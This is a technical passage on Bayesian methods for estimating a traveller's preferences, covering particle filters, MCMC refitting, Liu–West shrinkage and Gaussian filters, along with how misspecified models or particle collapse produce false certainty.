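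Their first problem is to estimate four parameters of fatigue crack growth from 100 noisy measurements of the crack's length. They used rejection sampling to draw 100,000 independent samples from each reference posterior, and ran every filter 50 times.

| Filter | Particles | Model evaluations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture without rejection | 5,000 | 0.5 million | Lowest |
| Mixture without rejection | 50,000 | 5 million | Comparable to moves |
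| Chopin's algorithm | 5,000 | 3.4 million | High |
| Tempering, final posterior only | 5,000 | 4.5 million | High |
| Tempering, rerun for all 100 posteriors | 5,000 | 190 million | High |

With equal numbers of particles, the moves gave clearly better estimates of both the means and the standard deviations, but the advantage was small for similar computing effort. The table also provides a check on the formula for computing effort. Beyond the 0.5 million evaluations for reweighting, Chopin's algorithm used 2.9 million, which is 580 per particle, or 5.8n. For four parameters, typical shifts and a threshold of half, the Gaussian calculation predicts a total between 4.4n and 5.4n, depending on how recently the last move took place. The crack model isn't Gaussian, so the close agreement is probably partly luck.

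The second problem, corrosion that varies along a beam, is much larger, with 50, 100 or 200 parameters. The posterior is exactly Gaussian, and a standard method, the Kalman filter, computes it without sampling. With 2,000 particles and one move per particle at each resampling, the filters with moves underestimated the posterior standard deviations in all 50 runs. They accepted about half of the proposals, so the acceptance rate did not reveal the error. This may be partly because the filters fit the proposals to the particles. If the particles are too concentrated, so are the proposals, and the filters accept them readily.

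Kamariotis and colleagues then added five more moves each time. With 50 parameters, the filters with moves estimated the standard deviations better than the mixture without rejection did. With 100 and 200 parameters, these filters still underestimated the standard deviations because they rejected most proposals in the later steps. The mixture without rejection did well at every size, but the posterior was Gaussian, which suits a Gaussian mixture, so the result may not carry over to other shapes. Kamariotis and colleagues suggest a different proposal, the preconditioned Crank–Nicolson sampler, whose performance does not depend on the number of parameters when the prior is Gaussian.

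A preference learner with six features is closer to the crack example than to the beam example, so these results are encouraging for the travel assistant. They also suggest that if the assistant makes too few MCMC moves, its average estimates may look reasonable while the spread is too small. It would then be more confident about the traveller's wishes than the answers justify.

### Uses in other kinds of learning

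Recent work also uses particles with moves to estimate other unknowns. *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS* (Masini, Viscardi and Baccini, 2026) extends Chopin's algorithm to an agent that learns how its environment responds to its actions. The paper tests the method on clinical trials in which earlier patients' results affect which treatment the next patient receives, a problem closely related to bandit problems. The agent knows the reward but is uncertain about the environment, the reverse of the travel assistant's position. *Causal Preference Elicitation* estimates causal graphs from experts' answers, and *BayesJudge* estimates the biases of AI judges. These systems show that the method is practical, but they don't show how accurate it would be for human utilities, because none of them estimates what a person values.

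### Where moves fail

Small moves cannot cross between separated peaks of the posterior. Suppose the prior has a cluster of backpackers and a cluster of business travellers, and after some answers each cluster's coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.3, with the centres 3 apart in the price coefficient. If resampling eliminates the business travellers, the covariance of the remaining particles reflects only the backpackers. A proposal would have to jump more than eight of its own standard deviations to come within two of the other centre, which has a probability below one in 10^15. Crossing in several small steps also fails, because the accept/reject step almost always rejects proposals in the improbable region between the clusters.

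Even when both clusters survive, they can have the wrong shares of the particles. Each resampling step changes these shares slightly at random, and the MCMC moves can't correct them if no particle ever crosses from one cluster to the other. Larger proposals help only if they land on values in the other cluster that fit the answers. The assistant could occasionally draw a proposal from the prior's other cluster, but fewer of these draws fit the answers as that cluster's posterior narrows. Drawing proposals from bell curves fitted to each surviving cluster works better, although it can't recover a cluster that has disappeared. A designer can avoid the problem by choosing a single bell-shaped prior, if it describes travellers reasonably well.

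Correlated copies are a more common fault, and they are harder to notice because the ESS is the same whether each particle has taken one step or fifty. Comparing independent groups of particles is still a good check. Sørensen and colleagues did this when they ranked 16 Formula 1 drivers from 68 races. They repeated the run with different random seeds and confirmed that the main results hardly changed.

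The assistant must also keep the full history of answers, including the features of both journeys in every question. For 600 answers and six features, this history takes up only a few tens of kilobytes, but some travellers may not want a company to keep it indefinitely. For long streams of data, the bigger obstacle is the time needed to reread the history.

Lai and colleagues limit both by dividing the data into windows. At the end of each window, they place a small bell curve on every particle, and the sum of these curves becomes the prior for the next window. Moves then use only the data in the current window. In a simulation with 14 parameters, 1,300 observations and ten million particles, windows of 300 and 500 observations gave almost the same posterior as the full history and cut the running time from about four hours to two. Windows of 100 took about one hour but changed the posterior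 noticeably. Each new window replaces the earlier data with a smoothed summary of the particles, which introduces error, so shorter windows save more time but introduce this error more often.

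## Adding noise, refitting from scratch and parametric approximations

An assistant that uses MCMC moves has to store every answer and reread the whole history at each move. Adding random noise to the particles is a cheaper way to get new values of θ. After each answer, the assistant changes every particle by

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + ε_t

where ε_t is a separate random draw for each particle and coefficient, with mean zero and variance q. The only extra work is drawing the random numbers. *Parameter Learning and Change Detection Using a Particle Filter With Accelerated Adaptation* (2018) traces the idea to a 1993 paper by Gordon and colleagues.

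This is the vehicle tracker's equation with the speed set to zero. The particles now represent beliefs about a traveller whose preferences change randomly between answers, with a standard deviation of √q. Last spring's answers would be weak evidence about such a traveller's journeys next winter. The actual traveller's preferences are fixed, so the assistant is discarding good evidence.

### Where certainty levels off

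Take a single coefficient and treat every distribution as a bell curve. Let P be the variance of the assistant's belief after an answer, and let s be the variance of the likelihood that one answer contributes. The noise raises P to P + q, and the next answer brings it down again:

1/P_new = 1/(P + q) + 1/s

Without noise, 1/P grows by 1/s with every answer, so P keeps falling towards zero. With noise, P stops falling once each answer removes only as much uncertainty as the noise has just added. Setting P_new = P gives

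P² + qP − qs = 0, so P = ½ · (√(q² + 4qs) − q)

which is close to √(qs) when q is small. The assistant's estimate then moves a fraction K = P/s of the way towards each new answer, and every later answer shrinks the influence of an old one by the factor 1 − K.

In the six-feature example, an evenly balanced question contributes a sixth to each coefficient, so s = 6.

| Noise variance q per answer | Standard deviation levels off at | Answers needed to get there without noise | Answers until an old answer's influence halves |
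|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.16 | 239 | 170 |
| 0.001 | 0.28 | 72 | 54 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 19 | 17 |

With q = 0.01, the assistant is as unsure after 600 answers as a noise-free one is after 19. If the true coefficient never moves, the average squared error of its estimate is P/(2 − K), about half of P. The assistant therefore reports a standard deviation of 0.49 when its typical error is 0.35. That error is still larger than the exact posterior's standard deviation, which would be 0.10. The added noise makes the assistant less accurate and also too cautious, rather than overconfident, as weight degeneracy does.

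A designer can reduce the noise over time. If the noise variance q falls as 2s/t², where t is the number of answers so far, the particles' variance keeps shrinking and stays at about twice its exact value. But the noise then does little to separate copies. At the sixtieth answer, it spreads them by only 13% of the particles' standard deviation.

Adding noise is the right choice if preferences drift. *(Sequential) Importance Sampling Bandits* (Urteaga and Wiggins, 2019) uses particles for agents that repeatedly choose among actions whose rewards may change over time, with unchanging rewards as a special case. If a traveller's preferences drift, q should depend on the time since the last answer. Adding the same noise after every answer implies that preferences change as much over sixty questions answered in one evening as over sixty answered in five years.

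### Liu and West's shrinkage

Liu and West (2001), in *Combined Parameter and State Estimation in Simulation-Based Filtering*, pull the particles together before scattering them. Let θ̄ be the mean of the particles and V their covariance. Each particle moves to

θ' = a·θ + (1 − a)·θ̄ + noise of variance h²V, with a² + h² = 1

The mean of the new values is aθ̄ + (1 − a)θ̄ = θ̄. The noise is independent of θ, so the new covariance is a²V + h²V = V. Without the pull towards the mean, the covariance would grow to (1 + h²)V each time. *Online state and parameter estimation in Dynamic Generalised Linear Models* points out that this excess accumulates, because each posterior that is too wide makes the next one even wider.

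Liu and West set a = (3δ − 1)/(2δ), where δ is a discount factor. *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods in the nimble R Package* (2017) reports that they recommend a δ between 0.95 and 0.99. With δ = 0.99, a is 0.995 and h is 0.10. If the coefficients for changes have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a particle at −0.1 first moves to −0.102 and then gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.03.

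When the particles follow a bell curve, the new values follow the same curve, so the assistant loses no information. *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for State and Parameter Estimation in Abruptly Changing* (2015) accordingly describes the filter as adding artificial noise without losing information. When the particles follow any other distribution, the mean and covariance stay the same, but the shape gradually becomes a bell curve.

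The damage can be seen in the example of the backpackers and business travellers, whose price coefficients form two clusters with centres 3 apart and standard deviations of 0.3. If the clusters have equal shares, the mean lies halfway between them, where there are almost no travellers, and the overall standard deviation is 1.53. Each step moves both clusters towards the mean and widens them with noise scaled to the gap between them. If the answers reveal nothing about price, the dip between the clusters disappears after 65 steps with δ = 0.99 and after 13 with δ = 0.95. Informative answers slow this down by removing particles that have moved into the middle.

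Shrinkage also preserves a covariance that is already wrong. If resampling has left only copies of a single value, V is zero and the formula adds no noise. An assistant therefore has to apply shrinkage from the beginning, while the particles are still diverse.

Published tests of the filter give mixed results. *Parameter Learning and Change Detection Using a Particle Filter With Accelerated Adaptation* tests it on one fixed parameter with a known posterior, and finds that the largest gap between the filter's cumulative distribution and the exact one stays roughly constant as observations accumulate. *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* (2025) runs the filter with 20,000 particles and δ = 0.99 on a simulated epidemic, and finds that it consistently overestimates the recovery rate, probably because of the shrinkage. The filter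 also had to track the hidden course of the epidemic in that test. The travel assistant has nothing equivalent to track, so the one-parameter test is the closer match, but it is weak evidence of how the filter would handle six coefficients at once.

### Starting again after every answer

Adding noise means the assistant doesn't have to reread the history, but one traveller's history is usually short. A program with sixty answers on file has so little data that it can discard its samples and draw new ones from the full posterior at each update.

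Linear rewards make this easier. Under Bradley–Terry, the logarithm of an answer's likelihood has second derivative

−p(1 − p) · (u·x)²

in any direction u, where x is the difference in features and p is the probability of choosing the first journey (with β = 1). This is never positive, so the curve never bends upwards, and neither does a sum of such curves. If the logarithm of the prior never bends upwards either, as with a bell curve, the posterior is log-concave and has a single peak. An MCMC run can start anywhere and never has to cross a valley.

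An early example is *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), in which Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of trajectories for a simulated car. After each answer, their program drew fresh samples of the reward's coefficients by MCMC and used them to choose the next question. Tung and colleagues use a similar method for delivery routes.

For six features, 10,000 Metropolis–Hastings steps with a well-chosen step size give about as precise an estimate as 500 independent draws. They require 600,000 likelihood evaluations after 60 answers and six million after 600, which takes a fraction of a second in compiled code. Over all 600 answers, refitting after every answer takes about 18 times as many evaluations as a particle filter with 2,000 particles and ten proposals per move. But the work is spread over the 600 pauses while the traveller compares two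 journeys, so they would hardly notice it.

Refitting from scratch with MCMC keeps errors from building up. A bad run affects only one question because the next run starts afresh, whereas a particle set carries forward the random errors of every earlier resampling step. For a single traveller with a handful of features and a few hundred answers, this is a strong reason not to use sequential particles at all.

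The case is weaker if the posterior can have several peaks, because a chain may never cross from one to another. Separate clusters in the prior can produce several peaks. So can a likelihood that includes a fixed chance of tapping the wrong button, because its logarithm flattens out for very surprising answers and so is not concave everywhere.

It also weakens if the likelihood itself is hard to compute. Hoegerman and Losey, in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023), study robot arms that learn from demonstrations. The probability of a demonstration ξ is

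exp(β·R(ξ, θ)) / Z(θ)

where R is the reward of the whole movement and Z(θ) adds up the same exponential over every movement the person could have made. Ordinary Metropolis–Hastings cancels the posterior's normalising constant but not Z, which changes with θ.

Ignoring Z can reverse the conclusion. In one of Hoegerman and Losey's examples, a robot must learn whether to carry a cup horizontally or vertically, and a person demonstrates the horizontal position. With β = 1 and no initial preference, their formulas imply that the robot should be 95% sure of horizontal, but without Z it would be 97% sure of vertical. They prove that for linear rewards with θ of length one, Z is constant only if the features of all possible movements lie on a sphere centred at zero, which is rare in practice.

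Their remedy is a double Metropolis–Hastings sampler. For each proposed θ*, an inner chain generates an imaginary demonstration ξ' by a person with that parameter. With symmetric proposals, the acceptance ratio becomes

[p(θ*) · exp(βR(ξ, θ*)) · exp(βR(ξ', θ))] / [p(θ) · exp(βR(ξ, θ)) · exp(βR(ξ', θ*))]

and both values of Z cancel. The result is exact only if the inner chain runs long enough, and every proposal now requires a simulation of its own. In simulations and user studies, the sampler inferred rewards more accurately than three simpler ways of handling Z. The travel assistant doesn't need it, because the sum for a choice between two journeys has only two terms.

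### Adaptive surveys in economics

Economists and marketing researchers also update beliefs about one person's preferences while that person waits for the next question. *Sequential Optimal Inference (SOI)* (Daviet, 2019) draws particles from the prior, uses them to find the best question and applies a sequential Monte Carlo update after the answer. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* also revises its posterior after every question. In simulations, its estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods.

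BACE (Bayesian Adaptive Choice Experiment) belongs to the same family. Drake, Thakral and Tô (2022) used it in *Wage Differentials and the Distribution of Job Amenity Values* to estimate how much pay individual workers would give up for features of a job, choosing each question for its information gain. The researcher supplies a model, a prior and a list of possible questions. tt-econ's project page, *Bayesian Adaptive Choice Experiment (BACE)*, doesn't describe how the software computes the posterior, so BACE is not evidence for either sequential particles or refitting.

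In *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Sauré and Vielma argue that exact Bayesian updates often require integrals over many dimensions, which leaves too little time to search for a good question. They instead approximate the posterior with a multivariate normal distribution, whose surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids.

### A bell curve instead of particles

With six features, a bell curve needs only 27 numbers: six for the mean μ and 21 for the covariance Σ. The extended Kalman filter updates them without looking at earlier answers. For a question with feature difference x, it computes the predicted probability p = σ(μ·x) and approximates the logistic curve near μ by a straight line with slope H = p(1 − p)x. Then

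S = HᵀΣH + v, K = ΣH/S

μ_new = μ + K(y − p), Σ_new = Σ − K·S·Kᵀ

where y is 1 if the traveller chooses the first journey and 0 otherwise, and v is the variance assigned to the answer. For the choice between journeys A and B, with a prior mean of zero, a prior variance of 1 and v = 0.25, the variance in the direction of x falls from 1 to 0.14. No weights are involved, so none can degenerate.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, extend this filter to rewards computed by a neural network. The covariance of all the network's parameters would be unwieldy, so their method, PreferenceEKF, tracks only 200 numbers z and sets

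θ = A·z + θ*

Here θ* is the network after brief training on eight labelled comparisons, and the columns of A are the main directions in which the parameters moved during that training. The filter keeps a Gaussian over z and samples complete networks from it to calculate information gain.

The experiments compared PreferenceEKF with four baselines on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes, with 12 random seeds per task. Each run used 60 questions from a pool of 150,000. Simulated annotators answered according to the Bradley–Terry model, preferring the worse trajectory 5% to 15% of the time. The baselines were an ensemble of separately trained networks, dropout (which randomly switches off parts of one network), a Laplace approximation (a bell curve centred on the trained parameters) and MCMC on the network's last layer. PreferenceEKF drew 100 networks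 from its posterior, while the ensemble had five members.

The score below is the normalised area under the curve of log-likelihood on held-out comparisons, which rewards fast learning.

| Method | PreferenceEKF's lead over it | Gain from chosen over random questions |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | – | 0.01 (p = 0.077) |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.01 (p = 0.064) | 0.03 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.05 | 0.12 |
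| Laplace | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Dropout | 0.25 | −0.02 (p = 0.825) |

The differences without a p-value are statistically significant. PreferenceEKF clearly beat three baselines but not MCMC, and choosing its questions by information gain was not significantly better than choosing them at random.

The filter's advantage over MCMC is speed. With chosen questions, it took 12 minutes, while last-layer MCMC took 780. It was also about five times as fast as the ensemble. The comparison favours the filter because it learns only from the newest answer, while the baselines retrain on all the answers. But when Zhou and Biyik limited every method to a similar amount of computation per update, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace failed to learn, while MCMC still worked but remained slower than the filter.

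PreferenceEKF still came first when every method used five networks, so the unequal sample sizes don't explain the result either. In a separate scaling test with three seeds, it gave the held-out answers a typical probability of 80% with five networks, against 60% for the ensemble. With 100 networks each, the figures were 77% and 73%, so a larger ensemble closes much of the gap but takes much more computation.

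PreferenceEKF also adds artificial noise, with a variance of 0.0001 per answer, to every component of z. In a direction that the questions give no information about, sixty answers raise the variance only from the prior's 0.07 to 0.076, so the runs were too short for forgetting to matter much. Much larger noise variances stopped the model from learning, and tiny ones caused numerical instability.

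The answer variance v, which Zhou and Biyik fix at 0.07, is more questionable. An evenly balanced choice has a variance of 0.25, so the filter overstates the information in such an answer by a factor of at least 3.6. For very predictable choices, it understates the information. PreferenceEKF nevertheless had the smallest average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies on one task with three seeds, so the errors may largely have cancelled there. They may not cancel when an assistant deliberately asks evenly balanced questions.

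### The price of a single peak

A bell curve cannot represent two kinds of traveller. For the backpackers and business travellers, a curve with the correct mean and variance gives a 26% probability that the price coefficient lies within 0.5 of the midpoint between the clusters, but the true probability is about 0.04%.

Zhou and Biyik acknowledge this limit and present their method as one for learning from a single annotator. When they trained on labels from a crowd of real people, no method predicted the answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. They suspect the annotators' preferences had several peaks. They suggest particle filters for such cases, although these would be slower, but didn't test one.

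Even a posterior with one peak can be lopsided. Suppose the traveller has chosen between two otherwise identical journeys ten times, and each time took the one that was €200 cheaper. These choices show that price matters but barely limit how much. With a prior variance of 1, the exact probability that the price coefficient is below −2.5 is 5.2%. A bell curve fitted at the peak gives 1.4%, so the assistant would underestimate the chance that the traveller cares intensely about price.

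For the travel assistant, refitting by MCMC is probably the best default. Particles with moves are worth considering when the history is long or the likelihood is slow to compute. A Gaussian filter suits rewards with too many parameters for either method. The following table compares the methods for six features and 2,000 particles, with ten proposals per particle at each move and 10,000 steps per refit.

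| Method | Likelihood evaluations per answer, averaged over 600 answers | Bias | Several peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting only | 2,000 | Too confident once few particles count | Yes, until the weight collapses |
| Artificial noise | 2,000 | Forgets old answers; too cautious | Yes, though resampling shifts their shares |
| Liu–West shrinkage | 2,000 | Little for a bell curve; distorts other shapes | Blurs them together |
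| Resampling with MCMC moves | About 166,000 | Small with enough moves; too confident with too few | Keeps surviving peaks but cannot recover lost ones |
| MCMC refit | About 3 million | Vanishes as the run gets longer | Only if the chains reach every peak |
| Double Metropolis–Hastings refit | About 3 million, plus an inner simulation at each step | Vanishes as both chains get longer | Only if the chains reach every peak |
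| Gaussian filter | 1 | Depends on how far the posterior is from a bell curve | No |

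## False certainty about what people want

After 120 answers, the travel assistant may report a 99% probability that the traveller would pay €60 to save two hours. The answers may justify that probability, in which case nothing needs fixing. But the assistant's model of how the traveller chooses may be wrong. Then even an exact application of Bayes' rule would produce too much certainty, and the assistant needs a better choice model. Or the assistant may have no particles near the traveller's true θ, which is a computing error and requires better computation.

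### When exact Bayes is overconfident too

The Bradley–Terry likelihood treats each answer as separate evidence. Suppose the traveller answers five similar questions every evening, and a passing mood shifts all five answers in the same direction by the same amount. The five answers then carry about as much information as one, but the model counts them as five. The variance of the assistant's estimate is therefore five times what the exact posterior implies, and a 95% interval contains the true coefficient only 62% of the time. Using more particles would not correct the interval, because they would only approximate the same posterior more accurately.

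*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) summarises a general theorem by Kleijn and van der Vaart. When the model is wrong, the posterior usually still narrows to a bell curve, but its width need not match how much the estimate varies from one dataset to another. The posterior's intervals can therefore contain the true value far less often than they should.

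The posterior can also narrow around the wrong preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that fitting a Bradley–Terry model finds the Bradley–Terry preferences closest to the real ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the pairs in the data. For example, a traveller might prefer train to bus, bus to plane and plane to train, each time with probability 80%. If the questions cover the three pairs equally often, the closest fit gives train, bus and plane the same score. After 300 answers, a model with one score per option and a vague prior would assign 95% probability to this traveller picking the train over the bus between 42% and 58% of the time.

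Mistakes about which options a person had have a similar effect. In an example from *I Know What You Meant* (2020), a person who cannot keep a cup upright spills it while showing a robot what to do. If the robot assumes the person could have kept it upright, it becomes confident that the person wants to spill. The paper proves that overestimating a person's options makes the robot more certain than it would be if it knew the true options, while underestimating them makes it less certain. A travel assistant overestimates the options if it assumes that a traveller rejected sixty flights when the screen showed only four.

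*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. A robot that assumes the person plans almost rationally concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. In the paper's experiments, using the wrong model of the person did much more damage than the irrationality did.

Small errors in the choice model are probably tolerable in many cases, but there is no general guarantee. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the model of the human can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Under further assumptions, however, the reward error is at most proportional to the model error, and in the paper's experiments it fell steadily as the model improved.

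### A small sample understates the spread only slightly

Weight degeneracy leaves the assistant with few effective particles. Whether this shrinks its reported uncertainty, as people often say, depends on where the remaining particles come from.

Suppose the assistant has K independent, equally weighted draws from the exact posterior of one coefficient, whose variance is V. It measures their spread around their own average, θ̄, which itself varies with variance V/K. The expected result is

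E[ (1/K) · Σ_i (θ_i − θ̄)² ] = V − V/K = (1 − 1/K) · V

With ten draws, the assistant understates the variance by 10% on average, and the standard deviation by a little over 5%. If the posterior is bell-shaped, though, about one in six sets of ten draws has less than half the true variance. Even if the choice model is right, the true coefficient lies outside the range of the ten draws 18% of the time (2/(K + 1) for K draws).

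If the weights stay equal and resampling adds no new values, each round of multinomial resampling multiplies the expected variance of N particles by 1 − 1/N. With 2,000 particles, a dozen rounds remove only 0.6% of the variance. A modest number of good posterior draws therefore gives an imprecise estimate, but it doesn't produce extreme certainty.

### When the gaps are wider than the posterior

The assistant's original particles come from the prior, and this is where serious overconfidence starts. Scatter 2,000 particles evenly at random over a six-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Dividing the cube into 2,000 equal cells would give each cell a side of

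2,000^(−1/6) ≈ 0.28

so the gaps between particles are roughly this large. From a point in the middle of the cube, the nearest particle is typically 0.202 away and the second nearest 0.234.

Now let the answers narrow the exact posterior to a bell curve around that point, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for each coefficient. The nearest particle then outweighs the second nearest by a factor of

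exp( (0.234² − 0.202²) / (2 · 0.03²) ) ≈ 2,300

The surviving particle has nearly all the weight only because it is the least bad of the prior draws. Fewer than one in ten million draws from the exact posterior would lie as far from the centre. The particle is off by about 0.08 in a typical coefficient, but the assistant reports a standard deviation of about 0.003, a tenth of the correct one. Reducing the error to 0.03 would take more than a billion particles.

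The factor 1 − 1/K does not apply here, because the surviving particle was never a draw from the posterior. The problem worsens with more answers, since the posterior keeps narrowing while the gaps between particles stay the same. *Parameter Learning and Change Detection Using a Particle Filter With Accelerated Adaptation* demonstrates this with one fixed parameter, the volatility of a simulated price series. The test started from evenly spaced particles, so no unlucky draw had left a large gap. As observations accumulated, the largest difference between the filter's cumulative distribution and the exact one still approached its maximum of 1. When the difference is that large, almost all of the exact posterior lies to one side of the last surviving value. *The Extended Parameter Filter* (2013) describes the values that survive repeated resampling as "highly unlikely to be correct".

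### Two seeds, two different travellers

A random seed determines which particles the assistant draws. Suppose it draws five with one seed and five with another, from a prior in which every coefficient is negative. The traveller's true parameter is (−1.2, −0.4, −0.1), so an hour is worth €33 and avoiding a change is worth €8. Both versions of the assistant receive the same 120 answers, 40 to each kind of question:

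- Journey A is €100 cheaper but three hours longer. The traveller picks it 20 times.
- Journey A is an hour shorter but has two more changes. The traveller picks it 22 times.
- Journey A is €100 cheaper and otherwise the same. The traveller picks it 31 times.

| Seed | θ (price, duration, changes) | Value of an hour | Value of avoiding a change | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.9, −0.1, −0.4) | €11 | €44 | 99.6% |
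| 1 | (−0.3, −0.4, −0.6) | €133 | €200 | 0.2% |
| 1 | (−1.8, −0.2, −0.5) | €11 | €28 | 0.1% |
| 1 | (−0.6, −0.9, −0.3) | €150 | €50 | under 0.1% |
| 1 | (−2.0, −0.3, −1.0) | €15 | €50 | under 0.1% |
| 2 | (−1.5, −0.8, −0.1) | €53 | €7 | 98.9% |
| 2 | (−2.1, −0.3, −0.2) | €14 | €10 | 1.1% |
| 2 | (−0.4, −0.6, −0.7) | €150 | €175 | under 0.1% |
| 2 | (−0.2, −0.2, −0.9) | €100 | €450 | under 0.1% |
| 2 | (−1.0, −1.1, −0.4) | €110 | €40 | under 0.1% |

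With the first seed, the assistant infers that the traveller hates changes and has plenty of time. With the second, it infers that the traveller is in a hurry and hardly minds changing. The estimated probability that the traveller would pay €60 to save two hours is 0.2% with the first seed and 99% with the second. A bell-curve approximation to the exact posterior gives roughly 70%.

Each winner was compared only with candidates that fit the answers poorly. The second winner fits the answers only 3.6 times as well as the first, so if both were on the same list, neither could be chosen with much certainty. The true parameter, which is on neither list, fits them 137 times as well as the second winner and about 490 times as well as the first. The two versions give standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.05 for the duration coefficient, although their estimates differ by 0.7. The exact posterior's standard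 deviation is about 0.15.

The same thing can happen with 2,000 particles instead of five when there are more features. In the earlier Gaussian calculation with six features, a single particle typically held most of the weight after 120 answers.

### Telling the causes apart

A designer can separate the causes by changing the computation while keeping the answers and the choice model the same.

| Check | Justified certainty | Wrong choice model | Too few particles |
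|---|---|---|---|
| New random seeds | Same result | Same result | Results often differ |
| Many more particles | Little change | Little change | Estimates move, and the spread usually grows |
| Long MCMC run | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees |
| Predictions of new answers | Match the observed frequencies | Wrong in a consistent pattern | Often wrong, but better after the MCMC run |

The computation should be checked before the choice model, because a particle set with large gaps can predict badly even if the choice model is right. *Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets* (2018) suggests that it may be enough to check that intervals stay stable as precision increases. This check doesn't work for a fixed approximation, such as a single bell curve, which has no precision setting to raise. A long MCMC run is a good reference for the travel assistant, provided its chains reach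 every peak of the posterior. Once the computation is sound, the assistant can test the choice model by predicting answers it hasn't learned from. If the traveller accepts only 60% of the offers to which the assistant gave a 90% chance, the choice model is probably at fault.

Simulation-based calibration could test the travel assistant's computation before any real traveller is involved. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) describes the procedure.

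1. Draw a θ from the prior and simulate a traveller's answers with the choice model.
2. Run the particle method on those answers.
3. For each coefficient, record what fraction of the posterior draws lies below the simulated traveller's true value.
4. Repeat with many simulated travellers. If the computation is accurate, the fractions spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the particles have collapsed to a single value, every fraction is 0 or 1, so the assistant fails the test at once. But Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) point out in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that an assistant that ignored all the answers and returned the prior would pass. They recommend also comparing quantities that depend on the data, especially the likelihood of all the answers. Even with this addition, the test cannot detect a wrong choice model, because the simulated travellers choose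 according to that model.

### Losing one of two readings

Suppose the assistant's prior contains two types of traveller. One is in a hurry, with coefficients of −0.5 for duration and −0.1 for changes. The other dislikes changing, with coefficients of −0.1 and −0.9. In every question so far, each extra change has added two hours. An extra change therefore costs either traveller 1.1 units of reward:

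2 · 0.5 + 0.1 = 2 · 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.1

If two hypotheses about what a person wants agree about price, they give every answer the same probability, so the answers can't distinguish them. The exact posterior keeps both at 50%.

King and Forsyth (2000), in *How Does CONDENSATION Behave with a Finite Number of Samples?*, analyse the same situation in video tracking. A stationary object appears together with its mirror image, and no observation can show which is real. A particle filter starts with half of its N particles on each and resamples after every frame. The number of particles on each position drifts at random until one position has none left, which takes about 1.4N rounds on average. With 100 particles and 30 frames per second, that is under five seconds. The probability that a position ends up with all the particles equals its initial share, so different runs end on different positions.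 Within one run, the estimate looks steady and the reported variance falls, even though the observations do not distinguish the two positions.

For 2,000 particles, 1.4N is about 2,800 rounds. Resampling a dozen times would typically shift the shares by only about four percentage points, so chance alone poses little danger while the particles are well spread.

The risk of false certainty grows when only a few particles represent each interpretation of a person's answers. Suppose a traveller may either dislike changing or be in a hurry, and the best particle for the first interpretation has a slightly worse price coefficient, so it gives each answer a probability 10% lower on average. After 80 answers, its weight relative to the best particle for the second interpretation is 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600. Resampling 2,000 particles leaves 0.4 copies of it on average, so the first interpretation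 has probably disappeared, even though the answers were evidence only against that particle's price coefficient.

Liu and West's shrinkage does not reliably preserve both readings either. *Structured Filtering* (2016) reports that the method often fails long before there are enough data to tell the possibilities apart.

### Why later evidence cannot repair the loss

Ten answers that each favour a possibility by four to one raise its probability from one in a million to about one half. But Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so a possibility with probability zero stays at zero whatever the traveller says.

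Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, says never to give a probability of zero or one to anything except logical falsehoods and truths. The name refers to a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. The assistant's designer can follow the rule by choosing a prior that covers every plausible traveller. But the particle set still gives zero probability to any region of θ that contains no particles, which breaks the rule.

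Suppose every surviving particle represents a hurried traveller, and the assistant then offers journeys that save an hour but add a change. A hurried traveller would decline 40% of these offers, and one who dislikes changing would decline 69%. If the real traveller declines ten in a row, the exact posterior probability that they dislike changing rises from 50% to 99.6%, but the assistant's estimate stays at zero.

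The assistant would have to draw new values from the prior or start MCMC chains from both types of traveller to recover the lost reading, and either method would have to use the full history of answers.

### When lost particles do no harm

A defender of particle methods can reply that a missing possibility matters only if it changes a booking, since the assistant's job is to book journeys. *Particle Filtering for Large Dimensional State Spaces with Multimodal Observation Likelihoods* (2008) makes a similar point about tracking. Missing a peak of the posterior does not affect performance if it never leads to larger errors later, but the filter loses the target if all the particles gather on the wrong peak.

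With linear rewards, the reply is stronger than it first appears. The expected reward of a journey depends only on the average θ, so an assistant that simply recommends the journey with the highest expected reward never uses the spread. Write θ̄ for the exact posterior mean, θ̂ for the particle mean and x for the difference in features between two journeys. The particles are certain to give the same recommendation as the exact posterior if

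|(θ̂ − θ̄)·x| < |θ̄·x|

that is, if the error in the average is too small to reverse the preference. Both seeds pass this test on easy choices. Faced with a journey that costs €200 more and saves two hours, they value the saving at €22 and €107, so both correctly decline. They disagree when the price is €60.

The condition has to hold for every choice the assistant will face, including those long after a reading is deleted. Deleting one of the two readings is harmless as long as each change adds two hours. On the first route where an extra change saves an hour, the hurried traveller gains 0.4 units of reward from it and the other loses 0.8. With both readings at 50%, the extra change has an expected loss of 0.2, so an assistant using the exact posterior advises against it, but one with only the hurried reading recommends it.

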